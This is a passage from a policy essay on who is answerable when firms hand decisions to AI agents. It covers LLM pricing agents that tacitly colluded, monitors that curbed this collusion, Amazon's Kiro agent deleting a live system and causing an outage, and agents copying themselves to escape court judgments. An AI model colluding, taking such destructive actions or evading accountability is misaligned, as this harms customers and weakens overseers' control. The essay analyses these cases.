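If the software learned to keep prices high without anyone asking it to, the stations also have an excuse of the kind Matthias described. The study can't show that this happened, but laboratory experiments show that it is possible. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simple learning programs reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the exercise with agents based on language models, mainly GPT-4.

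Two agents sold competing products over several hundred rounds. In each round, an agent saw earlier prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from previous rounds, and then set a new price. The instructions were to seek high long-run profits. They didn't mention cooperating with the rival, and the agents couldn't message each other. Prices still settled well above the competitive level. In their written plans, the agents often gave avoiding a price war as a reason for not cutting prices.

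Small differences in wording had large effects on prices. When the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competition law. A manager who understood the effect of the wording could also get high prices without asking for them, as with the profit dial in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues.

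GPT-4 is an old model, but experiments published in 2026 had similar results. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) examines markets in which firms choose how much to produce, and found that language models also kept prices above the competitive level there. Requiring a few dominant agents to respond competitively was enough to stop this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets in which firms use different language models, which is closer to what real rivals would do.

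*Institutional AI* (2026) tested remedies in a similar market. A written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Published rules, enforced by a separate program that looked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties, cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to about 6%. The result is encouraging, although a regulator could not see everything in a real market, as the researchers could in theirs. It also fits the insurers' case, in which a charge, unlike a promise, changes what firms do.

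Customers may also delegate their shopping to AI agents. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited these agents' biases. This harmed customers, although again nobody had explicitly agreed to anything.

These experiments come closer to Matthias's gap than the flash crash does, because the behaviour comes from the model rather than from a rule that somebody wrote. A firm that first used such an agent in 2023 could honestly have been surprised by high prices. A firm that starts using one now does not have that excuse if it never compares its prices with what they would be under competition, because it has chosen not to find out whether they are too high.

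### Why competition law struggles

Competition law mostly targets agreements between competitors. If two gas station owners meet and fix a price, they break the law even if the price is low. If each watches the other's posted price and decides that a price war would be pointless, they generally don't break it, although drivers may pay the same. Lawyers call the second case tacit collusion.

The law has good reason to draw the line there. A court can order people to stop meeting, but it can hardly order a station to ignore a nearby rival's price, and matching a rival's price cut is what competition is supposed to produce. Tacit collusion was also hard to sustain when people set prices, because they reacted slowly and misread one another. Software removes much of that difficulty without creating the meeting or message that a prosecutor would look for.

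The same rules that might forbid ten insurers from openly agreeing to a safety pact therefore offer little help against software that keeps prices high without needing an agreement.

### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, was an easier target for enforcers. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said the software enabled landlords to compete less and raise rents by using sensitive, unpublished data they shared through RealPage. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The landlords would not have needed to speak to one another, because each dealt with the same company and could know that its rivals did too.

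The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and later added several large landlords to the suit. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) describes the case as among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software. RealPage settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement the following May (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The company may no longer use competitors' unpublished data when it recommends a rent, or data on current leases when it trains its models (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). A monitor will oversee the company for three years.

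RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing under this settlement (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). The landlord LivCor settled in June 2026 "without any finding or admission of wrongdoing" (Colorado Attorney General, *LivCor Consent Judgment*, 2026). Greystar, another large landlord, separately agreed to pay $50 million to settle a lawsuit by tenants. These cases led to new rules and some money for tenants, but no court decided who was to blame. By contrast, Sarao admitted contributing to the crash, although he probably didn't cause it.

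Opinions differ on how much the settlement will change. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, calls the federal case "much ado about nothing" and tells landlords they can carry on mostly as before. Their daily work may indeed change little, since RealPage can still sell its software. But if the shared data kept rents up, removing it should lower them, and comparing rents before and after would test this.

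Two states went further in October 2025. New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data to produce recommendations, whether or not the data is public. California's law, which covers every industry, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another business into following the algorithm's prices. It also makes lawsuits over such conduct easier to start. Neither law would clearly apply to two petrol stations that each bought pricing software without consulting the other.

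The RealPage case shows neither a real problem of many hands nor a responsibility gap. Many landlords were involved, but one company could see what all of them were doing, and rents could rise without the software doing anything the landlords didn't expect. Enforcers regained some control because the landlords' decisions passed through a single supplier, much as the flash crash ended because orders passed through a single exchange.

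Economy-wide delegation could resemble either RealPage or the petrol stations. If most firms rent their agents from a few providers, regulators can monitor, regulate and, if necessary, sue those providers. Oversight will be much harder if each firm runs its own agent. The RealPage settlement may even push landlords towards doing so. A landlord that gives up RealPage's shared data could buy its own language-model agent, and if the laboratory results carry over to housing, its rents might stay high with no central company to sue.

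## Who could be held answerable

The tenants who blamed RealPage for their rents had one company to sue, whereas the public would have ten after a breakdown among the ten insurers. Governments, customers and the AI agents themselves might also be held answerable. For each, we can ask whether holding it answerable would be fair, whether anyone could enforce it, and whether it would make another breakdown less likely.

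### What ten firms would pay

Suppose the breakdown costs the public 100 and a court finds all ten insurers liable. Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share, which is 10. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full 100 from any one firm, which can then try to recover 10 from each of the other nine. Market-share liability divides the loss by each firm's share of the market, so ten firms of equal size again pay 10 each. The rules give different results when some firms can't pay.

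| Rule | Most that victims can collect from one firm | Cost to each firm if all ten can pay | Cost to each remaining firm if four are bankrupt | Total that victims receive if four are bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Joint and several | 100 | 10 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Market-share | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Joint and several liability seems the fairest of these to the victims, who had no say in whether the insurers delegated. It is hard on a firm that has to pay its bankrupt rivals' share of the damages, but that firm did contribute to the breakdown.

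Market-share liability comes from a case about DES, a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer and couldn't tell which of many companies had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Mosk (1980) wrote for a 4–3 majority of the California Supreme Court that the daughters could sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each maker would pay according to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the mother took. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that companies would pay without proof that they had caused the injury, and that the companies were no more able to disprove this than the daughters were to prove it.

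In a later DES case, the court decided that a company with 10% of national sales didn't have a substantial share. A victim who sued only one of the ten insurers would therefore probably lose under this rule.

The rule also suits the insurers less well than it suited the drug companies. Each daughter's injury came from one company's pills, so a company that paid its market share in every lawsuit would pay for roughly the harm it had done. The daughters only lacked evidence of which company that was. With the insurers, everyone may know exactly which ones delegated, but even complete evidence shows that no single insurer made a difference.

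Courts have ways around that difficulty. If two people start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, courts generally don't let both escape liability by blaming each other. A court could extend the same reasoning to ten insurers whose decisions were enough only in combination. A bigger obstacle is that a claimant normally has to show that the defendant did something wrong, and dropping human sign-off may be perfectly legal. Lawmakers would have to forbid it or make firms liable without fault.

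If they did, liability could change what the firms do. Suppose the loss of 100 is in the same units as the firms' scores. An insurer that expects all nine rivals to delegate gains 4 by joining them but owes 10 after the breakdown, so it keeps sign-off. However, if victims recover only a third of their losses, each firm owes 3.3 and delegates anyway. The deterrent also weakens as more firms delegate, since each would owe 16.7 if six did but only 10 if all ten did. A fixed charge of more than 4 doesn't weaken this way, and a regulator can collect it before anybody gets hurt.

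### What European law covers

The European Union is about to widen one kind of liability without fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. It will cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Makers will be liable for defective products even if they were careful, and they can't exclude that liability by contract. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim full compensation from any of them, which is known as joint and several liability.

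For compensation, this solves much of the problem Matthias described. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that it is likely, and the maker must then disprove it.

But a maker escapes liability if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. So some of Matthias's gap remains for harms that are new to everyone. This exception will shrink as researchers publish more. After Vaid's experiments, for instance, a maker could hardly rely on it for agents that learn from one another how to cheat.

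The insurers' victims would gain little from any of this. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money they lose. An insurance payment that arrives three months late causes a financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. Someone who went without treatment because of the delay might have a claim for the injury, but only against the agent's maker, and only if the agent was defective. An insurer that built its own agent could count as the maker, while one that rented an agent and left it unchanged generally would not. A defect would also be hard to show in the ten-firm example, because every agent works as intended.

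The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that an AI system had caused the harm. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposal because it thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025.

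Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay for. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and doesn't compensate people harmed by AI.

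In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member. One gap is the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, supply and use an AI system. A new directive could help with that and still not address the case of ten rival insurers. A presumption that an insurer's agent caused a loss helps someone who can't examine the agent's workings, but the insurers' defence doesn't depend on those workings.

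Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest a broader change in which the law could treat everyone involved in developing, supplying and using a technology as liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. It could also recognise partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem that one can't fix. They accept that this might discourage innovation and wouldn't close every gap. A duty to report would suit the insurers because it takes little effort to fulfil. An insurer that saw its rivals dropping sign-off and told nobody would then have broken its own duty, regardless of what the other nine did.

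Liability could also be based on who benefits. This would work better for the German petrol stations, which earned higher margins, than for the insurers. Once all ten insurers have delegated, they are all worse off, so there is no gain for a court to take away.

### Harms that liability rules can't reach

The harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, a gradual loss of people's influence over the economy and the state, may lack the date, victims and cost that a breakdown has. Suppose that over 15 years a country's firms and ministries hand most decisions to AI, and officials come to pay less attention to voters. Courts usually require people who sue to show a loss that sets them apart from everyone else, and no voter could do that. Influence also isn't property, and nobody can say how much money losing a tenth of it is worth.

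There may also be no defect and no broken duty, since every agent could have done what its owner wanted. Time limits are another obstacle. Under the Product Liability Directive, victims must sue within three years of when they should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable, and their right to sue generally expires after ten years. A harm that takes 15 years to become visible would fall outside the ten-year limit, even if the directive covered it.

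Dividing the payments differently wouldn't help, because several liability, joint and several liability, and market-share liability all require a measurable loss. Money would also be a poor remedy, since citizens who had lost influence would want that influence back, and a court can't order ten companies to return it. Preventing such a harm is mostly a job for governments.

### Governments

The regulator was responsible under the formal tests because it had the power to prevent the harm. A legislature has the same power, since it can require human sign-off at every insurer in its country. Foreign competition is a weak excuse for not using that power, because the rule can also bind foreign insurers that want to sell there. The excuse is stronger when the legislature is regulating companies that mainly export, since a strict country may lose their business to a lax one. It is strongest when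 the legislature is regulating its armed forces, because no domestic law can bind a rival's army.

Voters can punish a government for failing to act, but they choose between parties on dozens of issues, and few will change their vote over claims handling before anything has gone wrong. A legislature could make itself easier to question by requiring a minister to report each year how many insurers still check claims and whether the government intends to act.

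The law on shared responsibility between states is still fairly thin. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted articles on state responsibility. Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible for it, though it can't recover more than it lost. If two states jointly run an operation that damages a third, neither can send the victim to the other instead. Ten states that each handed military decisions to AI would probably fall outside this rule, because they would have committed ten separate acts. Each would then answer only for its own conduct under its own obligations.

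The International Court of Justice considered a harm with far more contributors in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found that scientists can trace how much each state has added to greenhouse gas emissions, and that an injured state can invoke one contributor's responsibility without involving all the others. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. To get compensation, however, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful acts of one or more states and the harm. If the link is clear but the amount of damage is uncertain, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum.

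A state that is breaking its obligations must also stop, and the Court said this duty applies whether or not anyone has suffered harm. This is the most useful part of the opinion for problems of many hands, because a state can't justify continuing by saying that the damage would have happened without it.

The opinion can't be applied directly to AI, because the Court relied on climate treaties and a long-standing duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and states have no comparable set of obligations about delegating decisions to AI. Emissions are also easier to measure than delegation, and each tonne adds to the damage, whereas the seventh insurer may add nothing. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. A treaty on military AI would have to create the obligations first. Even if no court could enforce it,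 other states could then object when a party broke a specific promise.

### Everyone who takes part

The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her "social connection model" for harms that have no obvious culprit. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother on low pay who faces eviction because of redevelopment, high rents and poor public transport. Her landlord, her employer and the planners all act legally and without malice. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young's view that people share responsibility for such injustices because they take part in the processes that produce them, even if they did nothing wrong. This responsibility is a forward-looking duty to work with others to change those processes, rather than blame.

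On this view, a customer who switched insurers to get faster payments shares responsibility for preventing the breakdown. So do the insurers' staff and the company that supplies their agents. Young proposed four parameters for deciding how much each of them should do.

| Parameter | What it measures | Who ranks highly in the insurers' case |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Ability to influence the process | The regulator, and any supplier that serves most of the insurers |
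| Privilege | Benefit from the process | Suppliers that earn fees, and customers who get faster payments |
| Interest | Stake in changing it | People whom a breakdown would hurt, and the insurers themselves |
| Collective ability | Access to organisations that can act | Insurers with a trade association, and staff with a union |

Interest is the most surprising of the four, because it gives victims some responsibility too. Young thought victims often understand an injustice best and should perhaps lead the effort to change it. That is a reasonable expectation for tenants in one building, but a demanding one for people who don't yet know that an insurance breakdown is coming.

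#### Is the model too vague?

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli argued in 2013 that the model is "intolerably vague" and leaves responsibility with "everyone in general and no one in particular". Guljar replies that they demand a precision that suits only courts. His example is a shopper worried about exploited workers. The shopper has little power alone but belongs to a union, benefits from low prices, and should take direction from the workers. This narrows down what the shopper should do, though it doesn't produce a list of duties.

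The reply only partly succeeds. The parameters are unweighted, so they can't determine whether a customer with a lot of privilege but little power should do more than a supplier with a lot of both but little interest in change. They do show that the regulator should act before any policyholder does, and an official who has read the table can't claim that everyone was equally responsible.

#### Does it let the powerful off?

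Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that people who fail in a forward-looking responsibility become guilty once the time to act has passed, and that never blaming them excuses their failure. Sharing responsibility widely may also help the powerful avoid being held answerable. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, describe how companies and commentators put the burden of AI's harms on its users. For example, people urge users to save energy by not thanking chatbots, and a small warning to check the answers leaves users to catch a chatbot's mistakes. They argue that, because attention is limited, talk of personal virtue tends to displace talk of laws.

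Young's emphasis on power is a partial defence, since it puts most of the burden on companies and governments. Guljar adds that guilt often makes people defensive, and that campaigners against sweatshops succeeded by organising pressure on large companies rather than making every shopper feel guilty. He also proposes "transformative sanctions", such as court-ordered reforms or bans on executives holding office, which are meant to change an unjust structure whether or not the target deserves punishment.

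But his test for using these sanctions is flawed because it requires a yes on all four parameters, including whether the target benefits from the structure. The ten insurers arguably get no benefit, so they would escape sanctions. They would also escape if the people at risk had not organised to demand anything, which is likely before a breakdown. A company shouldn't avoid sanctions because its harmful conduct turned out to be unprofitable or because its victims were slow to organise.

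The philosopher Matheson Russell (2026) offers a better answer to Nussbaum in a revised version of Young's theory. He argues that citizens and institutions have "duties of superintendence" to monitor, evaluate and manage how social systems work. These duties fall especially on states and other powerful actors. Those who neglect these duties can deserve blame even if no individual was culpable for directly causing the injustice. Russell thus accepts Nussbaum's point while keeping Young's view that taking part in the system isn't itself a wrong.

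Russell's duties resemble those of the overseers Thompson wanted organisations to appoint, but apply to whole societies. They would make it possible to blame an insurance regulator for never counting how many firms had dropped sign-off, without first proving that any firm had caused the breakdown. Requiring every policyholder to watch the insurance industry would be too demanding, but a policyholder could meet these duties by supporting a competent regulator and paying attention when it issues a warning.

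### AI systems as legal persons

Some researchers would add AI agents themselves to the list of possible defendants. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI agent could have a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote, and nobody would need to settle whether it is conscious. The paper's model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

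Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that have no traceable owner. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers might keep running for years after its owner dies. They doubt that requiring a human sponsor for every agent would be enough, because sponsors can disappear or claim that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. They suggest registering agents and requiring them to hold money or insurance that a court could seize. The court could also cancel an agent's registration, so that other businesses would refuse to deal with it.

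An AI agent may be able to escape a court's judgment by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, which a person can't easily do. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents to have permanent identities and records of which agent created which. The companies that provide the underlying models could refuse to run unregistered agents. This seems workable, partly because those companies are few and easy to find. The scheme would then depend on human organisations that courts can already hold to account.

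Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer C$812. The airline's defence would have been much stronger if the law had recognised the chatbot as a person.

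The example of the ten insurers shows how personhood could reduce what victims receive. Leibo and colleagues mention a Roman practice in which an owner gave a slave a separate fund for doing business and was liable only up to the fund's value. Suppose each insurer's agent has a fund of 2 and the insurer owes nothing beyond that. The ten funds hold 20 in total, so victims who lost 100 would be uncompensated for 80. Each insurer also risks only 2 to gain 4, so it has no reason to keep sign-off.

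Punishing the agents wouldn't prevent another breakdown either, because they didn't decide to remove the human check. Personhood is more useful for agents that really have no owner, because otherwise nobody would pay. Even then, it could encourage owners to hide, so they should remain fully liable if found, and the agent's fund should add to what they owe instead of limiting it. Much of the Pope's objection would then no longer apply. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee once suggested legal personhood for robots and AI, but Custers and colleagues report that the idea never reached the Commission's agenda.

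### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to assign, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. The researcher M. C. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the organisation that built or bought the machine.

Medsker and Virmani give the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which the company assigned in December 2025 to fix a fault in one of its cloud services. The agent deleted the live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Somebody did set those permissions, so Amazon's explanation has some basis. But the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent, and Amazon's rule that two people must approve such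 changes didn't cover agents. Whoever left that rule unchanged when Amazon introduced Kiro seems a better person to question.

A law requiring human sign-off could create crumple zones at all ten insurers. Medsker and Virmani argue that reviewers need enough time to think, real power to refuse, and information about why an agent proposes an action and whether it can be undone. A claims handler who has to approve 600 claims in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. If a bad payment gets through, the insurer can blame the handler who signed off on it.

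Competition would make this worse. An insurer that gave its handlers 40 seconds per claim instead of 48 would pay customers slightly faster, giving its rivals a reason to follow. The firms could then race each other again, legally cutting review time until sign-off was a formality. A useful rule would therefore set a minimum time per claim or a maximum number of claims per handler, and make a named executive answerable for meeting that limit.

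### Leaving some gaps open

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes accept responsibility gaps. He means for choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. People facing such a choice can pretend that there was a right answer, take full responsibility and carry the burden, or pass the decision to someone else. Each of these has drawbacks. Letting a machine decide, and accepting that nobody is fully to blame for the result, may spare a doctor years of guilt.

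This is persuasive for some hospital decisions, provided people remain answerable for how the machine ranks patients. It applies much less to competitive adoption. A common rule would remove the insurers' dilemma, and accepting the gap would make such a rule seem less urgent.

Danaher's argument is also a reason not to insist on finding a culprit. If an honest inquiry finds that each firm had a good excuse, it is better to report that than to blame a claims handler or the sixth firm to delegate. The victims still need money, and they can be compensated even if no one is to blame. The Product Liability Directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public revenue, for people injured by defective products when no liable company can pay. A national scheme for the insurers could also cover financial losses. If every insurer paid into it at the same rate,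 though, victims would receive their 100 but each firm would still gain 4 by delegating, so firms that had dropped sign-off would have to pay a higher rate.
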